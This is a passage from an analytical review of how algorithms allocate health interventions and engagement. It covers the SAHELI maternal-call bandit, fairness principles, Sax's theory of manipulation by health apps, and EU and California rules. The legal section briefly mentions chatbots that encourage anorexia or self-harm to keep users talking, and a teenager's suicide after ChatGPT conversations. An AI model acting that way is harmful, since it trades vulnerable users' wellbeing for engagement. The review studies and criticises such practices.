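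In the main simulations, the reward depended only on whether patients followed recommendations. The model can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever capacity is low. This would protect patients who keep following recommendations when worn out, whom most of the rewards in earlier trials would count as successes. Designers would still have to decide how much weight to give exhaustion.

### The missing trial

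UCB-BOLD requires a measure of a patient's capacity every day. Pulick and colleagues assume that daily check-ins provide it, with no missing answers and no added burden. SARA's results make it doubtful that patients would answer every check-in, and the active-measuring research exists because asking may add burden. Even a completed check-in would show only what the person was willing to report.

No trial described here has tested how much asking a question harms real users. SARA's 68 analysed participants supplied about 2,000 days of data, but the app asked for a report every day. A better trial would randomise whether the app asks on a given day. Researchers could then compare steps, app use, snoozing and responses to prompts over the following days. They could not use survey answers as the outcome, because there would be none on days without a survey.

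Such a trial might have to be large. In the simulations, a harm of 0.039 standard deviations was enough to make never asking the best policy. Detecting an effect that small on a directly measured daily outcome would take roughly 20,000 days of data, or about 690 people for 30 days each, if half the days had a survey and the days were independent. Effects on app engagement should be easier to detect because, in the model, surveys affect commitment only through engagement. The analysis would also have to include people who uninstall the app, since they are the most likely to have found the questions unbearable. Rabbi and colleagues planned one analysis of SARA that kept these people in the results by counting every day after an uninstall as a missed report.

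## A smoking-cessation chatbot and a maternal health line: who receives scarce human support

An automated prompt costs almost nothing to send, so the designers of the apps described so far limited prompts mainly to spare their users. But staff have limited hours, and time spent calling one user is unavailable for others. A system that maximises the total benefit of those hours will pass some people over. Studies of a Dutch chatbot for smokers and an Indian phone service for mothers have examined who those people are.

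### Occasional messages from a human coach

Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, studied Kai, a chatbot that prepares smokers and vapers to quit. In each of up to five sessions, Kai proposed an activity, such as listing reasons for quitting. At the next session, it asked the person to rate their effort on the activity from 0 to 10. Between sessions, each of the 679 participants had a 20% chance of receiving a message from one of two psychology students, who spent five to ten minutes writing it.

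A message raised effort at the next session by only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. The delayed effect was clearer. People who had received feedback at some earlier point reported 0.39 points more effort (95% interval 0.17 to 0.62) and rated themselves 0.29 points more likely to return, on a scale from −5 to 5 (0.08 to 0.50). Further messages added little.

The second result, which the abstract describes as increased retention, is based on participants' answers to a hypothetical question about whether they would have come back to an unpaid programme. Feedback made little difference to actual return rates. Of those who received it after the first session, 87.3% returned for the second, compared with 86.1% of the others. The study did not measure whether anyone quit smoking.

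Even the delayed effect of feedback may partly reflect the passage of time. The share of people who had ever received feedback rose from about 20% before the second session to 59% before the fifth, and the statistical model did not adjust for session number. If participants became more positive about the programme over time, the estimated effect of feedback would include some of that change.

### What a benefit-maximising policy does with a coach's time

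Albers and colleagues used the data to simulate longer programmes. They described each person by three ratings: how important it was to prepare for quitting (low, medium or high), how confident the person felt about preparing (low or high), and how welcome human feedback would be (low or high). This gave 12 states. The algorithm's reward was effort, and unlike a bandit, it accounted for how feedback now would change a person's later state.

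With unlimited staff time, the best policy gave feedback in ten of the twelve states. In the other two, people considered preparing to quit very important, but either their confidence or their appreciation of feedback was low. Albers and colleagues suggest that highly motivated people may find support controlling or take it as a sign that someone doubts their ability.

Withholding feedback in these states made little difference. After 100 simulated steps, average effort was 7.08 under the best policy, 6.97 if everyone always received feedback, and 6.32 if nobody did. The data averaged only about 39 real interactions with feedback per state, so the states identified might well differ in a new sample.

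The choice of whom to help matters more when staff time is short. Albers and colleagues imagined a service with 166 people and a coach who could write to about 58 of them (35%) a day. The benefit-maximising policy gave around 80% of the feedback to the people who would gain most from it. These people tended to be doing well already and to want feedback. People who put in little effort without help received less.

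Albers and colleagues therefore call even this standard model "value-laden". Counting everyone's effort equally does not make maximising it neutral, because a rule that helps whoever has waited longest also applies one standard to everyone, yet picks different people. A designer who chooses to maximise effort has already decided that waiting or struggling gives nobody a stronger claim.

To compare alternatives, Albers and colleagues adapted principles that Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel proposed in 2009 for allocating scarce medical resources, and added respect for autonomy. They also asked 449 participants to divide 100 points among the principles.

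| Principle | Whom the model favours | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefit | People whose effort feedback would raise most | 31 |
| Worst-off first | People who would put in least effort without feedback | 25 |
| Equal treatment | People who have waited longest since their last feedback | 22 |
| Personal priority | For example, younger people or those who contribute more to society | 13 |
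| Autonomy | People who would most welcome feedback | 9 |

Adding any of the other principles to the reward moved feedback towards the people that principle favours, usually leaving less for others. When autonomy was added, only about half the feedback went to those who would gain most. Adding the worst-off-first principle favoured people who were putting in little effort. They were less likely to want feedback or benefit greatly from it, so less went to people who did. A policy that weighted the principles as the smokers themselves did gave more feedback to people who were struggling or had waited a long time than the benefit-maximising policy did.

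The conflict between helping struggling people and respecting their wishes may be milder than it looks. The model counted appreciation as "low" at or below the median, which was 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, so many people in the low group would have been fairly pleased to hear from a coach. For people who don't want contact, a bonus for respecting autonomy is too weak, because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it. The app should treat them as unavailable, as HeartSteps does with people who are driving.

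### A thousand calls a week for 200,000 women

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, runs mMitra, a service that phones women with one- to two-minute recorded health messages during pregnancy and the baby's first year. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 90% of the women live below the international poverty line and that 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can call women to encourage them to keep listening and sort out problems, but there are far too few workers to reach everyone. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports 200,000 enrolled women and 1,000 live calls a week.

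Google Research and ARMMAN built SAHELI to choose whom to call. It went into use in April 2022 and had served more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in 2025. It uses a restless bandit, a model for dividing a limited number of actions among many people whose situations keep changing.

In bandit terminology, each option is an "arm", and here each woman is an arm. The bandit is "restless" because a woman may start or stop listening in any week, whether or not anyone calls her. SAHELI counts her as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It needs four probabilities for each woman, because her chance of being engaged next week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The reward is one point per engaged woman per week.

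Suppose Asha and Bina have both stopped listening. A call would raise Asha's chance of listening next week from 5% to 35%, and Bina's from 40% to 80%. Bina's immediate gain is larger. But once Asha is listening, she has a 90% chance of continuing from one week to the next, while Bina's is only 60%. If nobody calls again, the long-run value of a call is

$$\text{extra weeks of listening} = \frac{\text{rise in the chance of listening next week}}{1 - (p_{\text{stay}} - p_{\text{return}})} ,$$

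where $p_{\text{stay}}$ is the weekly chance that a listener continues and $p_{\text{return}}$ is the chance that a non-listener returns without a call. Asha's call is worth 0.30/0.15 = 2 weeks, and Bina's 0.40/0.80 = half a week. Bina drifts in and out anyway, whereas Asha would probably have stayed away.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of women is computationally infeasible, so SAHELI uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. For each woman, it calculates the largest penalty per call at which calling her would still be worthwhile. Health workers then call the women with the highest indices until the week's calls run out. This penalty works like the $\lambda$-minute penalty for each of Marta's prompts, except that the number of available calls determines the cut-off.

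ARMMAN had too few records of past calls to estimate each woman's probabilities separately. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the first version sorted women into 40 groups with similar listening patterns. It placed new women in these groups using details such as age, education, income and who owned the phone. A woman's chance of a call therefore depended partly on how similar women had behaved.

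### Better listening, and less certain gains in health

Two trials compared ways of choosing whom to call. In both, the comparison group received the recorded messages but no calls initiated by ARMMAN. The outcome was lost listening, calculated by taking the drop in the number of engaged women since the start for each week and adding up the weekly figures.

| Trial | How ARMMAN chose women | Calls a week | Reduction in lost listening |
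|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: 23,003 women, 7 weeks | Order of enrolment | 225 | 5% (p = 0.74) |
| | Restless bandit | 225 | 32% (p = 0.044) |
| Later: 9,000 women, 6 weeks | Restless bandit, standard training | 300 | 10% |
| | Restless bandit, decision-focused training | 300 | 31% |

In the first trial, the bandit's roughly 1,575 calls prevented the loss of 622 weeks of listening, about 0.4 weeks per call. The same number of calls made in order of enrolment prevented the loss of 101 weeks, or 0.06 per call. The difference between the two groups is less certain than these totals suggest (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues call it significant, but they use a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

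The later trial introduced decision-focused training, which adjusts the model to produce better call lists rather than more accurate predictions about every woman. This method did three times as well as standard training. But standard training achieved only 10% in this trial, compared with the original 32%, even though the groups received nearly three times as many calls per woman as in 2021. The two populations may have differed, or the original result may have been partly luck.

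Listening is also only a proxy for health, as app openings were in the drinking and diet apps. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts and made half of them eligible for calls. Each eligible woman could receive only one, because ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change. This limit kept women from being pestered and spread the calls among more of them. Months later, interviewers surveyed about 1,550 women without knowing who had received a call.

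In the first two cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had taken a call were still taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). Most other answers hardly differed between the groups, and the third cohort showed no significant improvement. Dasgupta and colleagues say this is because women in that cohort already listened more.

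The clearest difference was in answers about the baby's birth weight, where the called women scored 83.6% and the control group 76.6% (p = 0.008). Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this as better knowledge, but 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight. Only answers of 2.5 or more counted as correct, and 2.5 kilograms is the usual threshold for low birth weight. The score therefore seems to measure the babies' weight, and a real difference in weight would matter more than one in knowledge.

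Verma and colleagues conclude that better listening led to healthier behaviour, but the evidence so far shows only that it may have. The results cover 22 questions, so about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Two did, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 22 tests. The called group also included only women who had answered ARMMAN's call, while the control group included some who would not have answered.

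### Women whom the maximiser passed over

SAHELI's reward was the same for every woman who listened. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) interviewed ARMMAN staff for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* and learned that the system gave similar priority to women at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for little education, low income and not owning a phone. In a 2021 dataset, many of the calls went to women scoring 0 or 1, who the staff said had other sources of help.

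Jain and colleagues simulated the obvious remedy, rewarding the system only for keeping high-risk women engaged. This moved calls to the high-risk group, but within that group the algorithm still chose the women most likely to respond, so 388 of the 597 had no chance of ever receiving a call.

The researchers' own method lets a manager give a general instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk women, and works out individual rewards that would produce that pattern. In simulations, it left only seven high-risk women with no chance of a call. High-risk women listened more and some lower-risk women listened less, which ARMMAN's staff might accept. The method still needed testing with more managers before ARMMAN could use it.

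*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes "starvation", in which a woman who never speaks to a health worker disengages so far that a call would achieve little. The expected gain from calling her then falls, so the algorithm becomes even less likely to choose her, and this can happen to whole communities.

The eligibility rules exclude some people before the algorithm selects anyone. In Dasgupta and colleagues' trial, a woman was eligible only if she had answered a recorded message in the previous four weeks. This avoids wasting calls on dead numbers, but it rules out someone who has lost access to a shared phone for a month.

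### Two calls for four women

Suppose a health worker can make two calls, at most one to each woman. The table shows how many of the next 20 weeks each woman would be expected to listen.

| Woman | Without a call | With a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Meena | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Nasreen | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Padma | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Calling the women with the largest expected gains, Leela and Meena, adds nine weeks of listening. Nasreen and Padma, who listen least, get no calls, and the gap between Leela and Padma grows from 10 weeks to 15. Calling Nasreen and Padma, the two women in greatest need, helps them but adds only 2.5 weeks in total, 6.5 fewer than calling Leela and Meena. Choosing two women by lottery would add 5.75 weeks on average.

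A utilitarian who values a week of listening equally for everyone would call Leela and Meena, because those calls produce the most good from the worker's time. One objection is that a week matters more to Nasreen, who may have no other source of advice, than to Leela, who has a doctor in the family. Utilitarians can accept this and change the reward. If a week is worth more than twice as much to Nasreen as to Meena, maximising the total favours calling Nasreen. Changing the reward answers the complaint about Leela's advantages, but not the one about Padma, who will never receive a call if her expected gain is always smaller than someone else's.

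People who give priority to the worst-off hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. The strictest form of this view, called maximin, is to improve the position of the worst-off person or group before considering anyone else. (The Oralytics team's check on the user at the 25th percentile reflected a similar concern.) In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) give the standard objection that maximin can sacrifice enormous gains for others to achieve a tiny one for the worst-off. Under maximin, Padma's half week would take precedence even if the same call could give Leela all 20.

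The best reply is to give the worst-off extra weight without giving them absolute priority. Nash welfare does this by maximising the product of everyone's outcomes instead of the sum, so going from 2 weeks to 4 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. In the example, it selects Meena and Nasreen, for a gain of six weeks. Killian and colleagues simulated a diabetes programme in which fairer policies made outcomes three times more balanced between groups while keeping 90% of the maximum gain. How much gain a fairer policy loses in practice will depend on how differently people respond.

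The argument for equal chances is that all four women enrolled on the same terms and have the same claim to a call. A lottery treats those claims equally and does not depend on predictions, which may be wrong or reflect past disadvantage. But some calls then go to women who don't need them or won't respond. The first ARMMAN trial suggests that this waste is large, because calling women in order of enrolment, which also ignores expected benefit, had no detectable effect.

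Supporters of equal chances can combine a lottery with prediction. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) proposes giving each person a chance of help proportional to the expected benefit, so Leela would have a higher chance than Padma, but Padma would still have one. Another option is to reserve some calls for a lottery. At the rates in the first trial, reserving a fifth of the calls would have reduced the weeks of listening saved from 622 to about 518, or by 17%. The true reduction would probably be smaller, because the lottery would replace the algorithm's least promising calls first.

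A reserve of that size would do little for any one woman. With 200 lottery calls a week among 200,000 women, someone enrolled for 70 weeks would have about a 7% chance of receiving one. The calls would still be useful because they would reach women the algorithm would otherwise never choose. Data on how those women respond would correct predictions that are too pessimistic. The most defensible policy for ARMMAN is probably to weight the reward towards high-risk women and keep a small reserve of lottery calls.

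### Choosing how much weight need should get

A single formula covers the whole range between maximising the total and helping only the worst-off. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use the generalised mean of the outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1 .$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average, which a utilitarian maximises. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as Nash welfare. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst outcome counts.

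Few health workers could say which value of $p$ they prefer, and a small change in $p$ can produce a very different call list. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate a few policies that together cover the whole range of $p$. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough to ensure that, for any $p$, at least one achieved 60% or more of the best possible score. Staff can then compare how each policy would affect women of different ages and levels of education.

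This makes the choice easier to understand, but in Jain and colleagues' system a manager still decides on the women's behalf which groups should receive more calls. Albers and colleagues asked smokers how a coach's time should be shared, and the smokers gave less than a third of their points to maximising the benefit. ARMMAN's workers could put the same question to the mothers they call, including some who have stopped listening.

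## For-profit health apps: when engagement serves revenue

Universities and charities ran most of the systems described so far, and they earn nothing when people use an app more, whereas companies that sell subscriptions or advertising often do. In *Optimization of What?*, the philosopher Marijn Sax (2021) argues that companies promise popular for-profit health apps will improve people's health, but design them mainly to keep people using them and to turn users into paying customers. The companies therefore risk manipulating the people they claim to help.

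The argument concerns large consumer apps such as Headspace, MyFitnessPal and Fitbit, each with tens of millions of users. It leaves out non-profit apps and medical apps for specific conditions, which are often built with academic hospitals.

### From revenue to engagement

Sax argues that more active users mean more potential income for an app company, whether it charges for downloads or subscriptions, sells advertising or extra features, or makes money from users' data. Apple tells developers that "the path to monetization is through engagement". Companies therefore try to keep people in the app for longer and steer them towards the parts that bring in money. The industry calls turning users into profitable users "conversion".

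More use does not always bring a health app more income. Someone who has paid once for an app brings in nothing more by opening it every day, and a subscriber who forgets to cancel keeps paying without opening it at all. Use and income are most closely linked in apps funded by advertising, because each visit is another chance to show an advertisement.

Companies also have the tools to increase engagement. Google offers developers one tool that can track 500 events within an app and another that changes the app's appearance for a chosen audience. A company can use them to test continuously which version brings people back. This method resembles a micro-randomised trial, except that the outcome may be revenue and the participants may not realise they are in an experiment.

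Sax's main example is Headspace, a meditation app with soft colours and a sparse screen. It offers some exercises free and sells the rest individually, by subscription, or in packs on subjects such as coping with cancer. In October 2018, the company advertised for a data analyst to identify "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". It also wanted a vice-president to improve conversion and retention.

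Sax concedes that these advertisements suggest how Headspace works but do not prove it. They are also eight years old, and almost any consumer business wants to keep its customers. Better evidence would be the reward or target that the company's software maximises, but outsiders seldom see this. Google did publish a reward for one Fitbit programme in PEARL, and it was steps rather than app use or sales. This does not show what the rest of the Fitbit app was designed to increase.

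Sax also examines how the apps describe health. Fitbit told visitors to its website that fitness is not just about time in the gym but "all the time". MyFitnessPal presented itself as a calorie counter, yet its blog filled about 80% of the home screen and treated playlists, alarm clocks and skincare as health matters. Some posts were advertisements designed to look like articles, such as one about a yoga teacher's day that promoted skincare products and one about playlists that promoted headphones. If health covers everything a person does, a company can sell almost any product as healthy, and users always have another reason to come back.

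### Sax's definition of manipulation

Sax places manipulation between two more straightforward kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and leaves them to decide, while coercion leaves them no reasonable alternative. A manipulator interferes with how someone decides. In Sax's definition, four conditions must all hold:

1. The influence is intentional.
2. It serves the manipulator's ends. The manipulator disregards the other person's true interests, or serves them only because doing so is useful.
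3. It targets known, presumed or inferred characteristics that the manipulator can exploit.
4. The manipulator does not announce it.

Other philosophers describe the third condition in terms of vulnerabilities. Sax prefers "exploitable characteristics", because lawyers often associate vulnerability with fixed groups such as children, old people and people with disabilities. Anyone can have an exploitable characteristic, such as insecurity about their weight or a wish to be healthy. Sax adds that an app can create one by teaching its users to be preoccupied with their health.

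The fourth condition is weaker than it may look. Sax builds on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who hold that manipulation must be hidden. In their view, people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take this into account, so the decision remains their own. Sax replies with the example of a user who once worked in Headspace's data science department and knows all its techniques. This person might still subscribe because an offer arrived at a moment of insecurity, and could even explain afterwards why it worked. For Sax, the wrong lies in building a system that searches for people's weak points to profit from them, whether or not they know about the system.

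Sax considers manipulation wrong even when it doesn't leave people worse off, because it bypasses their ability to decide for themselves and treats them as instruments.

### How well the apps fit the definition

Three of the conditions are fairly easy to connect with engagement optimisation. Companies design their apps deliberately and learn from experiments which approach works on which users. A cheerful design and disguised advertisements make the commercial purpose harder to notice.

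The condition about interests is harder, because an app built for profit may still make people healthier. Sax does not try to settle whether the apps work, but argues that any improvement is a by-product, since an app designed for health would sometimes encourage people to use it less. The clearest case is people with eating disorders, for whom heavy use of a calorie counter can be dangerous. A company that maximises engagement indiscriminately will encourage them along with everyone else. The salt and blood pressure trials also give reason to doubt that more app use means better health.

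The intention condition is hard to apply when an algorithm finds the vulnerability. Suppose an app's software detects that people who have just recorded a binge are most likely to open the app at 11 p.m., and starts sending them messages then. Nobody at the company decided to exploit their shame. Sax would reply that the company knowingly accepted this risk when it chose to pursue engagement without exceptions. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but its choice sounds more like recklessness than intention.

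The definition also depends heavily on motive. Sax deliberately excludes tricks that people play out of concern for someone, such as a parent getting a child to stay in and do homework. The Oralytics gift messages, which relied on a feeling of indebtedness, would therefore not count as manipulation if the researchers cared only about participants' teeth. They might count if a toothpaste company sent them, even though participants would feel the same pressure. Commercial motives are a good reason for suspicion, but well-meaning designers can also bypass people's judgement.

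Sax also accepts that nobody has been manipulated unless the attempt succeeds, but argues that a company with tens of millions of users must succeed with some of them if it is really trying. This supports Sax's claim, which is only that the apps are risky, but it doesn't show how many people they affect.

### People who want to be pushed

Marta may have chosen her walking app because it keeps prompting her. Sax accepts that gentle encouragement to keep using an app can help some people reach their health goals, but objects to companies that push everyone to do so, whether or not it helps them.

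Manipulators work indirectly because they expect people to refuse if asked openly. Marta's app did ask, but she agreed only to reminders to walk, not to a subscription offer timed for the day when her step count disappointed her most. Her agreement can also expire, so if she asked for strict reminders in January, she should be able to stop them in March as easily as she started them.

If an insurer paid an app company $200 for each customer whose blood pressure fell by an agreed amount and stayed down for a year, features that only increase app use would cost the company money. Sax's complaint that health is a by-product would no longer apply, because the company would be paid for improving health.

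The company would still serve its customers' interests because doing so was profitable, which is enough to meet the second condition. But Sax insists that a commercial motive makes an app manipulative only if the company also exploits people's characteristics and obscures what it is doing. A company paid by results could do both, for example by covertly using shame to make people exercise. Payment by results removes one conflict of interest, but the company would still have a reason to concentrate on customers whose blood pressure was likely to fall and neglect the rest, even if they needed the most help, much as the Indian phone service's algorithm passed over women who were unlikely to respond.

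### One nudge or a whole relationship

Defenders of nudging usually judge influence case by case. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea in 2008, define a nudge as a way of arranging choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or making it much more costly. They point out that some arrangement is unavoidable. A food search has to list something first, and reminders must be on or off when someone installs an app. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether each nudge helps and how easily people can decline it.

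In the dissertation *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021), Sax accepts that influencing people is neither good nor bad in itself and that designers often do it responsibly, but argues for judging the continuing relationship between an app and its user instead of separate interactions. Even if nearly all advertising is slightly manipulative, as some philosophers think, Sax argues that a billboard shows everyone the same message in one place, whereas an app can draw on a person's past responses and contact them at any moment.

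Suppose a weight-loss app sends Marta a weekly message about her progress. For most of the year, the messages praise what she has achieved. In the month before her subscription is due for renewal, the software selects messages about her setbacks, because people who feel they are failing are more likely to renew. Every message is accurate and polite, so someone who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

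A defender of nudging can accept this example and judge the policy instead of the single message, which seems the best way to settle the disagreement. The company chooses the policy and the reward behind it, and an outsider with access could examine both. Critics would still need to show what an app does to people before condemning it for how it makes money, which is a sensible requirement of the case-by-case approach.

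Sax proposes a duty of care that would make companies that collect large amounts of data about their users responsible for not targeting health-related weaknesses for commercial gain. They could use the same data to decide whom to leave alone. For example, a calorie counter could stop prompting someone who records dangerously little food. Sax suggests that European consumer law might already support such a duty.

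### Empowerment and consent

Companies and health authorities often praise health apps for empowering people. Sax objects that the conditions that allow an app to empower people are largely the same ones that allow it to manipulate them. For example, an app could use data showing that someone eats when lonely to time either an offer of support or a sales pitch.

Burr and Morley (2020), in *Empowerment or Engagement?*, question whether empowerment is an adequate standard for digital mental healthcare. They argue that the concept can obscure ethical problems in how patients engage with the technology and what they experience. They examine these problems using five principles: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice and explicability (whether people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it).

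A mood tracker shows why one standard is not enough. Someone with depression might gain information and control over their own records, and so count as empowered, while spending every evening looking at a graph of how bad they feel. Another person might be too unwell to use the tracker at all. The first case is a concern under the principle of avoiding harm, and the second under the principle of justice.

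In *Taking the Person Seriously*, Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) argue that commercial platforms threaten personal autonomy when they use reinforcement learning to adapt people's surroundings continuously. They also argue that data protection law, including the European Union's, is poorly equipped to deal with this threat.

Consent is also a problem. When Marta accepts "personalised notifications" on her first day, the policy that will choose her messages on day 90 does not exist yet. The software will learn it from her data and other users' data, so the company cannot describe it in advance. The HeartSteps participants could not know their future policies either, but they had agreed to a study of fixed length that an ethics board had approved.

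A company could instead ask for consent to what it does control, including what the algorithm maximises, which data it uses and how often it may contact people. It would have to ask again before changing the algorithm's reward from steps to subscription renewals. It would also need to offer a version that does not learn, because agreement means little if the alternative is losing the app. Even then, consent cannot replace limits on what companies may target, because people can understand an influence and still be steered by it, as Sax's former Headspace employee shows.

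### Why sending fewer notifications is not enough

Even a company interested only in revenue has a reason to limit notifications, because annoyed users leave. Let $m$ be the average income from one message, $q$ the amount by which the message raises the chance that the user quits, and $L$ the income the company expects from a user who stays. To maximise revenue, it should send the message when

$$m > qL .$$

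The product $qL$ is a burden cost, like $\eta$ in HeartSteps, but it measures lost income rather than annoyance. Suppose a message earns 4 cents and a user who stays is worth $20. Marta and Pavel find the messages equally irritating. Marta could easily switch to another app, but Pavel has three years of food records in this one.

| User | Rise in the chance of quitting | Burden cost | Does the app send the message? |
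|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.3% | 6 cents | No |
| Pavel | 0.05% | 1 cent | Yes |

The burden cost gives Marta some relief. Pavel gets none, because his irritation is unlikely to lose the company money. It least protects the people who find it hardest to leave, including those too anxious about their weight to stop recording meals. A burden cost tuned to prevent dropout has the same flaw in a research trial, but nobody there profits from it.

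A company can also interrupt people less while exploiting them more. Suppose an app sends 30 messages a month and persuades 3 users in 100 to buy an upgrade. A new algorithm identifies the two moments each month when people feel worst about themselves, sends messages only then, and sells the same number of upgrades. Interruptions fall by 93%, which looks like a great improvement if burden is measured by counting prompts, even though every sale now depends on reaching people when they feel worst.

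An app can steer users without interrupting them. A person with an eating disorder who opens a calorie counter 20 times a day may never receive a notification. A cap on notifications would not change the calorie targets, streaks and disguised advertisements they see each time.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Two recent laws limit what companies may do to hold people's attention or change their behaviour. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It remains in force as of December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*,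 a 2026 amendment added bans on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The law firm Freshfields explains that distorting behaviour can be the objective or just the effect of a practice, and that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The ban could therefore cover some of the unplanned results of a learning algorithm that fit awkwardly into Sax's definition. But it is much narrower in another respect, because Sax considers manipulation wrong even when it does no further harm. Pressuring someone into a $60 subscription would probably not cause significant harm, but a chatbot that encouraged someone with anorexia to eat less, because this kept them talking, might well do so. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a similar example of chatbots that promote self-harm.

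The European Commission's guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system is transparent, allows free and informed consent and complies with other relevant laws. A reminder to walk should easily meet this test if it is openly explained and people can turn it off.

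A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines' examples include a game that analyses children's behaviour and gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A fitness app for teenagers that worked the same way could be at risk. However, the ban relies on the kind of fixed categories that Sax wanted to avoid, and they don't include ordinary insecurity about one's weight.

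In principle, the Act's bans apply to any health app in the EU that uses AI, whether or not it is run for profit. They do not cover a reminder that follows a simple rule written by people, such as Drink Less's daily 11 a.m. message, because such software does not count as AI under the Act. According to the Act's introductory text, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's consent, and lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. Ordinary engagement optimisation in a wellness app is therefore probably legal under these provisions unless someone can connect it to serious harm.

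Penalties for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. National authorities enforce the bans case by case. To prove that a learning algorithm exploited people, an authority would probably need the company's records of what the algorithm maximised and whom it contacted.

### California's compulsory interruption

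The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notice tells the user to take a break and reminds them that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

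The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. A talking wellness coach could fit this definition, but a step counter, a calorie diary or a library of meditation exercises does not. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot can be covered even if it was not designed for companionship. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 300* (2026), notes that companies market some companion chatbots for therapy and that others offer mental health support. A coach for quitting smoking, like the Dutch chatbot Kai, would be covered only if it could also meet its users' social needs. The duty to remind users to take breaks applies only to those known to be minors.

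The trial designers treated interruptions as a burden on users and tried to keep that burden low. California requires break reminders because the interruption may lead people to stop chatting. An algorithm rewarded for long conversations would receive less reward whenever a reminder worked.

The requirement is mild, though. The law requires no notice for a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes, and only two for one who talks for seven hours. If the wording never changes, users may stop noticing it, as many of Park and Lee's students did with their alarm. The law also does not restrict the techniques that keep people talking. The enacted text has no rule against unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, although BillTrack50 (2025) describes the bill as preventing them.

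The requirement for break reminders may also be about to lapse. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the earlier duties towards users known to be minors. Eichen and Leong write that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. Neither statute appears to require break reminders during those six months.

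Much stronger protections take effect in July. By default, companies will have to turn off push notifications for children and cap use at one hour per continuous session and two hours per day. Only a parent will be able to change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks or asking children to spend money to keep the relationship going. Companies that do not determine their users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, including adults.

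One rule requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated both as a medical device and under federal health privacy law. A general wellness chatbot could still talk to a 15-year-old about sleep or exercise, but it could not offer to treat the child's depression.

A time limit can also end a conversation when a distressed teenager most needs it. The law partly addresses this by requiring a clear referral to a crisis service. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.
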